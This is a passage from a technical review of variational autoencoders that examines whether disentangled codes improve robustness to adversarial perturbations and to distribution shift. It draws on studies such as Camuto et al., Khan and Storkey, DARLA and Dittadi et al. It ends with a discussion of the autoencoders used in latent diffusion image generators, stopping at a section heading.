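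The earlier example of coloured discs also suggests that separating factors cannot by itself stop these attacks. Rotating the code for hue and size by 45 degrees mixes the two factors, so MIG falls sharply. But a perturbation that moved the old code by 0.3 still moves the new code by 0.3, and if the decoder undoes the rotation, the reconstruction changes by the same amount as before. A linear classifier that reads both latents can also undo the rotation, so it is no easier to fool than one that reads the old code.

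Alignment could still matter to a program that uses only some of the latents. The argument also applies only to rotations. Two codes that bend and stretch the factors differently may differ in both smoothness and disentanglement.

### How large a perturbation a VAE can absorb

A classifier fails at a definite point, when its answer changes. A VAE's reconstruction changes a little with any perturbation, and it also varies from one sample of the code to the next. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore defined robustness in terms of probability. A VAE is r-robust to a perturbation δ of the image x if the perturbed image's reconstruction is more likely to land within distance r of the clean reconstruction than outside it:

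P(‖g(μ(x + δ) + σ(x) × ε) − g(μ(x))‖ ≤ r) > 0.5

Here μ and σ are the encoder's means and standard deviations, ε is the random noise, and g is the decoder's output. The clean reconstruction is decoded from the mean without noise. The formula treats σ as unchanged by the perturbation because Camuto and colleagues found that attacks degrade reconstructions mainly by changing the means.

The margin R is the size below which every perturbation passes this test. Camuto and colleagues prove that it is approximately at least

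R ≥ (smallest σ × Φ⁻¹(p)) / ‖J‖

The Jacobian J lists how strongly each latent's mean responds to each pixel, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared responses. Here p is the probability that the encoder's noise alone leaves the reconstruction within r, and Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations (0 when p is 0.5, about 1 when p is 0.84).

If the smallest σ is 0.2, p is 0.84 and ‖J‖ is 0.1, the guaranteed margin is about 2. Doubling the noise raises it to 4 if p stays the same, but more noise also scatters the reconstructions. If p falls to 0.69, the margin is back to 2, and if p falls to 0.5, no margin remains. This is another reason a very large β can be harmful.

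Raising β changes both the encoder's noise σ and its Jacobian J. Camuto and colleagues show that in a β-VAE the best encoder distribution is proportional to p(z) × p(x|z)^(1/β), so a larger β gives the image less influence over the code. In the earlier linear-decoder example, where hue had a squared column length of 9, raising β from 1 to 4 with the decoder fixed increases the noise in the hue latent from 0.32 to 0.55 and lowers its response to the image from 0.30 to 0.23. The ratio of noise to response more than doubles. On MNIST, Camuto and colleagues found that noise rose, the Jacobian shrank and margins widened as β increased.

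The bound does not favour giving each factor its own latent. Rotating the code leaves ‖J‖ unchanged. In the linear example with β = 1, the smallest noise variance is 0.10 when hue and size have separate latents and 0.17 when the latents mix them, though the mixed code's reconstructions also scatter slightly more.

Camuto and colleagues tested the role of noise directly by adding a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviations while training models on MNIST. Models trained with larger constants had wider margins, and their decoders gave the original image a higher probability after an attack. The researchers could not test the Jacobian as cleanly, because penalising it made the VAEs worse at generating images.

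Their bound treats the encoder as linear near each image, so it is exact only for perturbations small enough for this to hold. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) avoids this approximation by limiting the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, for any input. Together with fixing or bounding the encoder's noise, these limits guarantee a minimum margin.

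At every Lipschitz constant tested, these VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE, and the margins were larger when the constant was smaller. The estimated margins always exceeded the guaranteed ones, as they should, but many of the guarantees seem to have been loose, so a VAE can be much more robust than its certificate indicates. The improvement came from limiting how sharply the networks respond to changes in their inputs, which does not require separate latents for separate factors.

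### The directions in which encoders are most sensitive

‖J‖ measures an encoder's total sensitivity, but an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the worst direction. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, showed how to find it. For a small perturbation η, the squared movement of the code is approximately

ηᵀGη, where G = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

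Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of the encoder's means and standard deviations. The matrix G is called a pullback metric because it uses distances between codes to define distances between images. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which a perturbation of a given size moves the code furthest, and its largest eigenvalue is the squared distance the code moves in that direction divided by the squared size of the perturbation.

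For example, the two-pixel encoder from earlier with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 has a largest eigenvalue of 0.5, and the worst perturbation of length 0.1 moves its latent by 0.07. The encoder with weights of 10.5 and −9.5 has a largest eigenvalue of 200.5, and the worst perturbation of that length moves its latent by 1.42. This perturbation raises one pixel and lowers the other, which never happens in the training images.

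The matrix also helps explain why random noise does so little harm. An encoder with ten latents outputs 20 numbers, so to a first approximation, at most 20 independent directions in the input space can affect its output. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its input space has 784 dimensions. On average, at most about 2.6 per cent of a random perturbation's squared length lies in the directions that affect the output.

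Khan and Storkey found that a single step along the top eigenvector could leave images of digits, clothes and faces looking much the same while greatly changing their reconstructions. They then trained β-VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10. As β rose, the largest eigenvalue fell and attackers needed larger steps to do the same damage. The eigenvalue could have fallen partly because the codes lie closer together, so the larger steps are better evidence of robustness.

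They also report that sensitivity became more even across directions, but the evidence is weaker. They measured evenness by the entropy of the eigenvalues and treated lower entropy as more even, but entropy is normally highest when values are equal. Their formula also does not scale the eigenvalues to sum to 1, so the score can fall just because the eigenvalues shrink.

Khan and Storkey also lowered the largest eigenvalue without raising β, using mixup. This technique blends two training images and requires the encoder to map the result to the same blend of their codes. The decoder must turn the blended code back into the blended image. This trains both networks on points between the training examples. Rotating the whole code doesn't change the added penalty, so the penalty doesn't directly encourage latents to align with factors.

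Another defence corrects the code when the VAE receives an image, without changing the trained networks. According to Khan and Storkey, *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) shows that attacks push codes into regions where few or no codes normally lie, and proposes Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to correct them. MCMC takes random steps that gradually settle into a chosen distribution, such as the true posterior. This could help because an attacked image still looks like the original, so a good decoder should give it a higher probability from a code near the original's than from the code the attack produced. The correction also doesn't require latents that match factors.

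### Attacks on the code itself

A disentangling penalty appears to have a different effect when the attacker bypasses the encoder. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* considers systems that transmit codes, which someone could alter before they reach the decoder. One experiment applied the attack described earlier, with an all-black target image, to β-TCVAEs trained on MNIST with β values of 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50. It measured how well image quality held up as larger changes to the code were allowed.

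Between β = 1 and β = 50, this robustness score fell by 14 per cent under LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, and by 12 per cent under SSIM, which compares their structure. Most of the decline came above β = 10, by which point the score had fallen by only about 2.5 per cent under LPIPS and 1 per cent under SSIM. Under a third measure, FID, the score was lowest at β = 10 and then rose.

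The paper concludes that stronger disentangling may reduce robustness to changes in the code. But it assumes that a higher β means more disentanglement and reports no disentanglement score. MNIST labels give only the digit, not factors such as slant or stroke width, so computing MIG would require labels for those factors. The experiment shows at most that a large penalty weight reduces this robustness on one simple dataset.

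This result is compatible with the greater resistance to attacks on images. An attack on an image passes through both the encoder and the decoder, whereas an attack on the code affects only the decoder. Suppose the encoder multiplies a change in a digit's slant by 0.5 and the decoder multiplies the result by 2, which reconstructs the slant correctly. If a penalty halves the encoder's multiplier to 0.25, the decoder must multiply by 4 to reconstruct the slant as well as before. A change of 0.1 in the code then alters the output by 0.4 instead of 0.2.

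The decoder does not have to compensate in this way when the encoder responds to a pixel pattern that never occurs in real images. A penalty can reduce that response without harming reconstruction, so it weakens attacks on the image while strengthening attacks on the code.

There is reason to expect a disentangling penalty to bring codes closer together in this way. The divergence term keeps each latent's overall variance near 1, and this variance is the sum of the variance of the means and the average variance of the noise. If the penalty raises the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.5, the standard deviation of the means must fall from about 0.95 to 0.71. A code change of fixed length then covers more of the distance between the codes of different images. But noise also trains the decoder to tolerate small shifts, which may be why the measured decline was small.

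In the same paper, deterministic autoencoders, whose encoders add no noise, resisted code attacks better than matching VAEs. Their LPIPS scores were about 14 per cent higher on MNIST but almost the same on CelebA. This fits the explanation above, because without noise the codes themselves can spread across the whole prior.

### Causal disentanglement in classifiers

In *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about disentanglement, but they studied image classifiers and used the word differently. Their four models divide the representation of an image into a causal part, which should describe the object that the label names, and a confounder part, which should hold everything else, such as background and lighting. If attacks exploit accidental links between backgrounds and labels, separating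 the two parts should make a classifier more robust.

They measured separation as 1 minus the distance correlation between the parts. Distance correlation measures dependence and is zero only when the parts are independent. They trained each model on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked it in seven ways. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, averaged over the attacks. Adversarial training means the model saw attacked images during training.

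| Model | Separation | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | 0.93 | No | 35.1 | 23.3 |
| CausalAdv | 0.85 | Yes | 80.5 | 45.4 |
| DICE | 0.33 | Yes | 79.3 | 39.7 |
| CaaM | 0.06 | No | 83.6 | 4.5 |

Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, greater separation went with a smaller drop in accuracy under attack (a correlation of −0.82). Its correlation with accuracy under attack was only 0.43 and not statistically significant. The two measures can differ because a model with low initial accuracy has little to lose. This is mainly why CAMA, the only VAE-style model of the four, lost just 11.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it was right about half as often as CausalAdv.

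The strong correlation also depends heavily on CaaM, which had the least separation and no adversarial training. Leaving it out of the published figures reduces the correlation from −0.82 to about −0.48, which is not significant with nine results. CausalAdv and DICE offer a fairer comparison because both had adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv had a separation score of 0.90 and DICE had 0.20, but their accuracies under attack were similar, at 23.7 and 22.3 per cent.

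Ness and colleagues acknowledge that four models and three fairly simple datasets cannot settle the question. They also found that late in DICE's training on CIFAR-100, separation increased while accuracy under attack fell. Even a firm result would be weak evidence about whether each latent matches a single factor, because a causal part that is independent of the background can still mix an animal's shape, size and colour.

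### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most of the VAE studies changed disentanglement and smoothness together by raising β. To separate their effects, researchers would need to change one while holding the other fixed. They could use a few labelled images to align the latents with factors in one group of VAEs and leave another group unaligned. Both groups would need the same encoder noise, sensitivity to pixel changes and reconstruction error. A second comparison would keep disentanglement scores equal and vary the encoder noise. Attacks in both comparisons should have the same limit on distortion size.

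Camuto and colleagues' noise test comes closest to the second comparison, but they did not report disentanglement scores. Willetts and colleagues compared MIG with attack loss, but noise could vary along with β in their models. Neither team changed the alignment of the latents while holding smoothness fixed, and it is unclear whether anyone else had done so by 2026.

If smoothing explains the protection, the first comparison should show little difference and the second a large one. The experiment should also include classifiers that use only the latents relevant to their task, because the rotation argument does not apply to them.

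## Whether disentangled codes help with new combinations and shifted data

A code that resists attack may still fail under distribution shift, as when a robot trained in a simulator is moved to a real room. Researchers have therefore tested codes on shifted data separately. Their results conflict, partly because the tests change different things about the data.

### Three kinds of shift

If a VAE trains on dSprites images in which squares appear only on the left, while hearts and ellipses appear everywhere, a square on the right is a new combination of a familiar shape and a familiar position. Extrapolation involves values outside the training range, such as positions on the right if no shape appeared there during training.

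Factors can also be correlated in training but not when the model is used. If most large discs in the training set are red and most small ones are blue, a model may treat redness as a sign of size. It will then misjudge the size of discs in data where colour and size are unrelated. This can happen even if every value and combination appeared in training, including a few small red discs.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, grouped tests of unseen combinations by how much they left out of the training data. For an easy test, they split the range of each of the five dSprites factors into three parts, giving 3⁵ = 243 blocks of images, and removed one block, which contained small ellipses in one corner at certain angles. For a harder test, they removed every image with a square in its right half, whatever the square's size, angle or vertical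 position. These images make up a sixth of the dataset.

A model can handle the missing ellipses by treating them like the very similar ellipses around them, whether or not its latents match the factors. Squares on the right have fewer close neighbours in the training set, so they are a better test of whether a model can recombine what it has learned.

### When only the predictor meets the shift

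In a system that uses a VAE's code, both the encoder and the predictor can fail. The predictor, such as a classifier or a robot's controller, turns the code into an output. The encoder is often trained on a large unlabelled dataset and the predictor on a small labelled one, so an input can be unlike the predictor's training data but similar to the encoder's.

The coloured discs show how separate latents can help in this case. Suppose the encoder was trained on discs of every hue and size, but only discs with a hue of 0 have size labels. In the rotated code, u = (hue + size) / √2 and v = (size − hue) / √2 are equal on every labelled disc. A predictor can therefore fit the labels perfectly by computing size as √2 × u, but it then predicts a size of 3 for a disc with a hue of 2 and a size of 1. In the separate code, the hue latent never varies on the labelled discs, so a decision tree cannot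 split on it and correctly predicts 1.

The benefit of disentangled codes depends on the type of predictor. A linear regression that fits the labels with the smallest possible weights would compute size as (u + v) / √2. This formula is correct for every hue, so the regression gains nothing from having size and hue in separate latents.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* tests prediction on shifted data. It trains gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, to predict one factor from the codes of 10,000 labelled images that all share the same value of a second factor. The test images have every other value of that second factor. The encoders had trained on pairs of images covering the full range. Accuracy was lower than without the shift, but the two ranges overlapped considerably. Codes with higher disentanglement scores tended to give more accurate predictions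 under the shift, but the study reports this relationship as rank correlations, which don't show how many points of accuracy a user would gain.

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test on images of a robot finger and a cube. The researchers rendered a million images in a simulator and took 1,809 photographs of the real robot. The seven factors were the finger's three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Only training on pairs produced highly disentangled codes, and 29 per cent of the models trained this way had a DCI disentanglement score above 0.99.

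They then trained predictors to read the factors from the codes and tested them under several shifts.

| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Familiar to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cubes | Seven other colours | Yes | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
| Four colours | Four other colours | Yes | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
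| Eight colours | Four new colours | No | Weaker, but still present for trees |
| Simulated images | Photographs | No | Minor at best |

Dittadi and colleagues say the predictors in the first two rows differ because trees split on one latent at a time, whereas a neural network can learn to separate mixed latents given enough data. The networks seemed to benefit from disentanglement only when it was very high.

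Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, had already found a benefit in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Their system trains a β-VAE on unlabelled images, freezes the encoder, and trains the agent on the codes. In one task, the agent moves around a room in a 3D game, gaining a point for each can or balloon it picks up and losing a point for each hat or cake. During training, the agent met cans and hats only in a green room, and the researchers then tested it with them in a pink room. The encoder had already seen every object in both rooms, so the combination was new only to the part of the system that chose actions.

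The researchers compared DARLA with agents that learned directly from pixels and with agents that used other encoders, including a β-VAE with a lower β whose latents mixed objects with rooms. DARLA did significantly better than the runner-up in most tests. The researchers report a median improvement of 2.7 times across all tasks and learning algorithms, though they also give it as 270.3 per cent, which would strictly be 3.7 times. The agents' reward in the game had a correlation of 0.6 with a disentanglement score, so differences in that score account for about a third of the variation in reward.

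### When the encoder meets unfamiliar images

The last two rows of the table test the encoder as well as the predictor. Disentanglement predicted accuracy less well when the cube colours were new to the encoder, and hardly at all on photographs. The original arguments for robustness depend on the encoder still putting the right values in the latents, and training on simulated images does not ensure this for photographs.

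Adding random noise to the training images worked better. The noise included smooth light and dark patches that roughly imitated real lighting. Training with noise clearly improved accuracy on new colours and photographs, but made no difference on images like those the encoder was trained on. With this training, the predictors located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5 per cent of its range along each axis.

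DARLA's results on a robot arm seem to conflict with this. The agent learned to reach for objects in a simulator. Researchers then tested it with new camera positions and object colours, and on a real arm. The encoder had not seen such images, but DARLA still beat the version with mixed latents, including on the real arm.

The two studies produced disentanglement in different ways, which may explain the conflict. Dittadi and colleagues got their most disentangled codes by training on pairs, with β no higher than 4, whereas Higgins and colleagues raised β, which also made the code smaller. On the robot task, their disentangled code used 8 of its 32 latents, while the mixed code used all 32. A smaller code may leave out details that differ between simulated and real images, such as shadows and reflections. Compression could account for some of DARLA's advantage on the real arm, although Higgins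 and colleagues credit disentanglement.

One study suggests that some factors transfer between synthetic datasets better than others. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) reports that a VAE trained on coloured dSprites could be used, without further training, to identify floor and wall colours in 3DShapes, even from a single latent. These colours cover much of the image. Orientation transferred less well, even between datasets that both included it.

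### Why perfect codes can fail on unseen combinations

Montero and colleagues trained plain VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and 3DShapes, then tested them on reconstructing images left out of training. All the models passed the easy test and failed both the harder test and extrapolation. More disentangled models did no better, but their errors were different. Given a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models drew a clear shape that had appeared there in training, such as an ellipse.

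None of these VAEs was perfectly disentangled, so imperfect codes might have caused the failure. To check, the researchers removed the encoder and trained a decoder on the true factor values. This decoder scored better overall at reconstructing the unseen images, but it still could not draw the missing combination.

The decoder can fail because training does not constrain its output for codes it never receives. It learns to draw squares on the left and hearts and ellipses on both sides, but many different functions fit these examples. Some process shape and position separately, while others output an ellipse for the code "square" on the right, even though shape and position are separate inputs.

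*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) describes the same failure in a simpler task, drawing a blurred spot at given coordinates. Networks received the correct horizontal and vertical positions but still failed in regions missing from the training data, because later layers mixed the two coordinates again. Making the networks render the coordinates as patterns in pixel space improved the results.

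The encoder can fail too. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, studied where it places unseen combinations. This is hard to judge when the latents are mixed, so they used a task that encourages each factor to have its own latent. The network received two images and an instruction such as "take the shape from the second image and everything else from the first", then encoded both images, combined the codes, and decoded the result. The models they examined typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95.

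Even so, the encoders put the missing combinations in the wrong place. Codes for squares on the right overlapped with codes for other shapes the model had seen there. The error was smaller on MPI3D, a set of images of objects moved by a robot arm, but the codes were still shifted and more scattered than usual. A predictor that uses the shape latent would therefore get a wrong value as input. The failures also occurred in models with a different decoder and a different training objective.

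Unseen combinations are not always this difficult. The earlier *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) tested a VAE whose decoder receives the coordinates of every pixel along with the code. The training images showed circles everywhere except in the middle. The two position latents remained almost evenly spaced across the missing region, whereas the latents of a VAE with a standard decoder were highly entangled. But the dataset had only one shape, and the missing positions lay between positions in the training data, so the test required interpolating position but not combining different shapes with new positions.

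Schott and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of methods in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. According to Montero and colleagues, the study covered 17 approaches and found moderate success on some artificial datasets, such as 3DShapes, but much weaker performance on more realistic images and harder tests, such as extrapolating from small and medium objects to large ones. Schott and colleagues also found that when one factor was outside its training range, the models could still infer the others fairly well. For example, a model might misjudge the size of an unusually large cup but still recognise its colour.

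### Factors that are correlated in training

Leaving combinations of factors out of the training set also makes the factors dependent. After the squares on the right are removed from dSprites, 40 per cent of the remaining images show a shape on the right and 20 per cent show a square. If shape and position were independent, 8 per cent of the images would show squares on the right, but none do. A code that matched the factors perfectly would therefore have dependent latents on this training set, and a penalty on total correlation would push the VAE away from that code.

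The same conflict arises when no combination is missing. Suppose hue and size are jointly normal, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so that large discs tend to be red. A code that stores them separately has a total correlation of 0.51 nats, by the formula given earlier. Their sum and difference are independent, so a code that stores those instead has a total correlation of zero. This second code fits the VAE's prior better but mixes the factors.

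After division by √2, the sum of size and colour has a variance of 1.8, and the difference has a variance of only 0.2. Under a strong penalty, encoding the difference may not improve reconstruction enough to outweigh the added penalty. If the VAE drops it, a large blue disc and a small red disc can get the same code, and no predictor that uses only the code can tell them apart. This does little harm while such discs are rare, but it does more when the correlation disappears and they become more common.

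In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble and colleagues (2020) trained many models on images with correlated factors and found that the latents reflected the correlations. Training on pairs of images could fix this, as could correcting a trained model with a small number of labels. Dittadi and colleagues' robot images provide an example of the first remedy. The robot's finger cannot pass through the cube, so some combinations of factors never occur, but the most disentangled models generated them anyway, with the fingertip inside the cube.

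Correlations in the training data also affect how a VAE reconstructs images. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) trained models on images in which shape and colour were correlated, then tested them on images in which the correlation no longer held. On 3DShapes, the baseline models usually reproduced the object's colour, but often gave it the shape that had gone with that colour in training. Higgins and colleagues avoided this problem in DARLA's game by showing the encoder every object in every room before the agent began to learn. This approach requires encoder training data without the correlation.

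Correlated factors can also lower the disentanglement scores of a perfect code, as in the earlier example of gender and hair length. Suter and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, therefore measure the effect of interventions, in which an experimenter sets a factor to a chosen value without regard to the others. Their interventional robustness score asks how far a latent moves when its own factor stays fixed and other factors change:

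score = 1 − (largest shift with the factor fixed) / (largest shift when any factor may change)

The first shift is averaged over the values of the fixed factor. Suppose that, at a fixed size, changing the hue moves the size latent by up to 0.3 from its average for that size, and that changing any of the factors can move it by up to 1.5 from its overall average. The score is then 1 − 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.8. Because the score uses the largest shift, even a rare hue lowers the score if it disturbs the latent. The interventions change only listed factors, so a high score does not guarantee that the latent will stay fixed when something else changes, such as the camera.

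Suter and colleagues assume that factors can share a common cause but do not directly cause each other. In many scenes they do. The position of a lamp affects the length of a shadow, for example, but lengthening the shadow in a picture does not move the lamp. Yang and colleagues (2020) built a VAE for such cases, *CausalVAE*, which relates the factors by

z = Aᵀz + ε

Here ε holds independent causes, and A is a learned table of how strongly each factor influences the others. If a user changes the lamp's latent, the model changes the shadow to match. But training requires labels for the factors, and even if A is accurate, the encoder may still fail to recognise a lamp in an unfamiliar kind of image.

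### Separating factors or keeping more information

A disentangled code can also help because it contains more information, or more of the relevant information, than the code it is compared with. A study has to account for this difference to show that the arrangement of the latents matters. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) came closest to doing so, although its test involved no distribution shift.

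"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" tested VAE codes on puzzles like those in some IQ tests. Each puzzle has a three-by-three grid of images with one missing, and the solver must choose which of six images completes the pattern. For example, the object in each row might keep the same colour. The researchers trained 360 VAEs without labels, using six methods on modified versions of dSprites and 3DShapes, and then trained ten puzzle-solving networks on each VAE's codes.

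Early in training, networks with more disentangled codes solved more puzzles. FactorVAE disentanglement scores predicted their accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. Since most of the VAEs reconstructed images well, the advantage probably came from how the codes were arranged. Locatello and colleagues had not found that disentanglement reliably reduced the number of training examples needed for a simpler prediction task, so the benefit may depend on how difficult the task is.

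The advantage was temporary. By 100,000 training steps, disentanglement was no longer strongly linked to accuracy, and reconstruction error had become a better predictor. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so the first 20,000 steps alone covered 640,000 puzzles. A network trained on enough puzzles can learn to use an entangled code, but it cannot recover information that the code has lost.

The studies of distribution shift separate these explanations less well. DARLA's more disentangled encoder succeeded despite keeping less information than its rivals, but compression could be the cause of that success. In Dittadi and colleagues' study, more disentangled codes also gave better predictions without shift, and among models trained on pairs, they came with better reconstructions. Some of their advantage under shift may come from being better codes in general. Training the same predictors on a model's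 original latents and on a rotated version could test this, because rotation mixes the factors without losing information.

### Real data and large pretrained encoders

Later studies have not settled whether disentanglement helps with unseen combinations. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, call the ability of standard disentangled models to handle them "extremely limited" and instead study models that give each object in a scene its own code. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the question an open debate and notes that most of the negative results come from unsupervised models and models with a separate code for each object. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) focuses on factors that interact, because highly disentangled models can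 still fail on them.

Some newer results on real data are more favourable, although they do not involve VAEs in which each latent matches one factor. *GDLAM* (2026) learns from robot videos and summarises the change between frames in a code that stands in for the robot's action. It divides this code into four groups of numbers intended to carry different information. It had lower error on familiar data than models with one undivided code, and its error rose less on unfamiliar data. This supports the idea that separation helps, but the grouped code was also more informative to begin with.

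*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the evidence on disentanglement as mixed or limited. It also cites a 2024 study by Abbasi and colleagues, in which more disentangled CLIP models (which learn from images and their captions) did better on unseen pairings of objects and attributes. The 2026 paper itself argues that if a model handles new combinations, its code must be a sum of one part per factor, with the parts for different factors at right angles to each other. This condition does not require one latent per factor, since a rotated code can also meet it, and meeting it does not guarantee that a model will handle new combinations.

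Large pretrained encoders may also improve robustness, even though they are not trained to separate factors. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested them in agents that handled objects on a table or drove a simulated car. In the table tasks, an encoder trained from scratch did better than pretrained ones on familiar scenes and under modest shifts. In the driving task, pretrained encoders that were frozen or only partly retrained held up under a severe shift, while fully retrained ones did well under a mild shift but collapsed under the severe one.

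DARLA showed a similar pattern with one of its learning algorithms, A3C. Letting the agent adjust the encoder while it learned its task made transfer significantly worse. With another algorithm, DQN, the adjusted encoder transferred very well, which Higgins and colleagues could not explain. Keeping an encoder fixed after broad training may thus protect it from fitting a narrow task too closely, whether or not its latents match factors. The 2025 study did not measure disentanglement, but Schott and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, because their 17 approaches included both VAEs designed for disentanglement and networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All the approaches struggled on the same shifted images, so neither disentanglement nor pretraining was enough.

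## Meaning and sensitivity in autoencoders used today

Most of the VAEs in these experiments were small models trained on simple images such as digits, rendered shapes and cropped portraits. Two other kinds of autoencoder are now much more widely used. One compresses images for generators such as Stable Diffusion. The other, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a language model's internal activations into parts that people can try to interpret. Neither is trained like a β-VAE, but researchers have asked whether each one's code is meaningful and whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly.

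### The code inside an image generator

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, note that training the strongest diffusion models that work directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days, and that much of the computation went into details too fine for people to notice. To build their latent diffusion model, they first train an autoencoder, then keep its weights fixed while a diffusion model learns to generate the autoencoder's codes. To make a new picture, the diffusion model turns random noise into a code, and the decoder turns that code into an image.

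SD-VAE, the autoencoder of the original Stable Diffusion, encodes an image as a spatial grid. A 256 by 256 pixel image becomes a grid of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers at each, so 4,096 numbers replace 196,608 pixel values. Earlier VAEs usually compressed the whole image into a single vector with no spatial layout. Rombach and colleagues kept the layout because their diffusion network was designed to use it. Keeping it let them compress the images only mildly and preserve more detail.

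The autoencoder was trained mainly for reconstruction. One part of the objective rewards reconstructions that look similar to the original according to another trained network, and another part rewards those that a different network cannot distinguish from real images. The divergence from the prior has a weight of only about 10⁻⁶. The latent that added about 3.3 nats to the loss in the earlier β-VAE example would add less than a millionth of a nat here. Any pressure the divergence term exerts towards separate factors is therefore a tiny part of this objective.

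Dieleman (2025), in *Generative modelling in latent space*, argues that at the usual weights the divergence term does little more than suppress outliers and keep the codes at a reasonable scale, so these autoencoders are now variational mostly in name. Giving the term more weight would worsen reconstruction, as it does in a β-VAE.

Rombach and colleagues intended the autoencoder to remove imperceptible detail and left the diffusion model to learn what an image shows. In Dieleman's example of a dog in a field, a good code records that a region is covered in grass but not where each blade is, and the decoder fills in plausible blades. He calls such codes "advanced pixels" because, displayed as pictures, they still look like noisy, low-resolution versions of the images.

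### How much semantic content the code holds

When an autoencoder has thousands of latents, researchers rarely check whether each one matches a factor. Instead, they usually train a linear probe, a single linear layer that predicts an image's class from its frozen code. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The probe's accuracy measures how easily the class can be read from the code. Rotating the code mixes the latents without changing the accuracy a probe can reach, so a high score is not evidence of disentanglement.

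In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared SD-VAE with three networks pretrained to produce useful visual features. They trained a decoder for each pretrained network so they could also compare reconstructions. The table gives the reconstruction error as a Fréchet Inception distance (FID), where lower is better. FID measures how much two sets of images differ in the statistics of features computed by a trained network.

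| Encoder | Probe accuracy (%) | Reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 8.0 | 0.62 |
| MAE-B | 68.0 | 0.16 |
| SigLIP2-B | 79.1 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2-B | 84.5 | 0.49 |

SD-VAE also scores low in other tests. Its score is no higher than 5 per cent in *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (2026). *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) reports very low separability between classes for the Stable Diffusion 2.1 autoencoder.

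A code with a low probe score can still contain the class information, in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract. The decoder can rebuild a recognisable dog from the code, so a deeper network could decode the image and then identify the dog.

Newer autoencoders may score better. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes the autoencoder of FLUX.2, a more recent image generator, as already well aligned with semantic structure. The FLUX.2 encoder also produces code distributions with larger variance than those of earlier designs that prioritized reconstruction.

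### Aligning the code with pretrained features

Making an autoencoder reconstruct more accurately can make the generator worse. Yao, Yang and Wang (2025) showed this in *Reconstruction vs. Generation* by storing more information at each grid position. They then trained a second set of autoencoders (VA-VAEs) whose codes also had to resemble a pretrained network's features.

Their alignment loss has two parts. The first compares the code at each grid position with the pretrained feature at the same place, after a linear layer has given the two the same length:

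loss = average of max(0, 1 − m − cosine similarity)

With a margin m of 0.5, a similarity of 0.3 adds 0.2 to the loss, and any similarity above 0.5 adds nothing. The margin leaves the code some room to store details for reconstruction. The second part compares relationships between positions, so patches with similar pretrained features should also have similar codes. Either part alone improved generation only slightly, but together they improved it much more.

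The table shows the effect of aligning the code with DINOv2 features, using the smaller of two generators.

| Numbers per position | Reconstruction FID, plain | Reconstruction FID, aligned | Generation FID, plain | Generation FID, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 21.20 | 19.25 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 31.90 | 19.93 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 45.81 | 29.86 |

Alignment slightly worsened reconstruction in each case but greatly improved generation from the larger codes. It also made the generator train up to 2.7 times faster. The 21.8-fold speed-up that Yao and colleagues advertise is for their whole system relative to an older one, and much of it comes from a better generator. With the ordinary SD-VAE code, their changes to the generator alone reduced its FID from 19.50 to 7.13 after the same number of training images. The full system eventually reached 1.35.

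### Replacing the encoder

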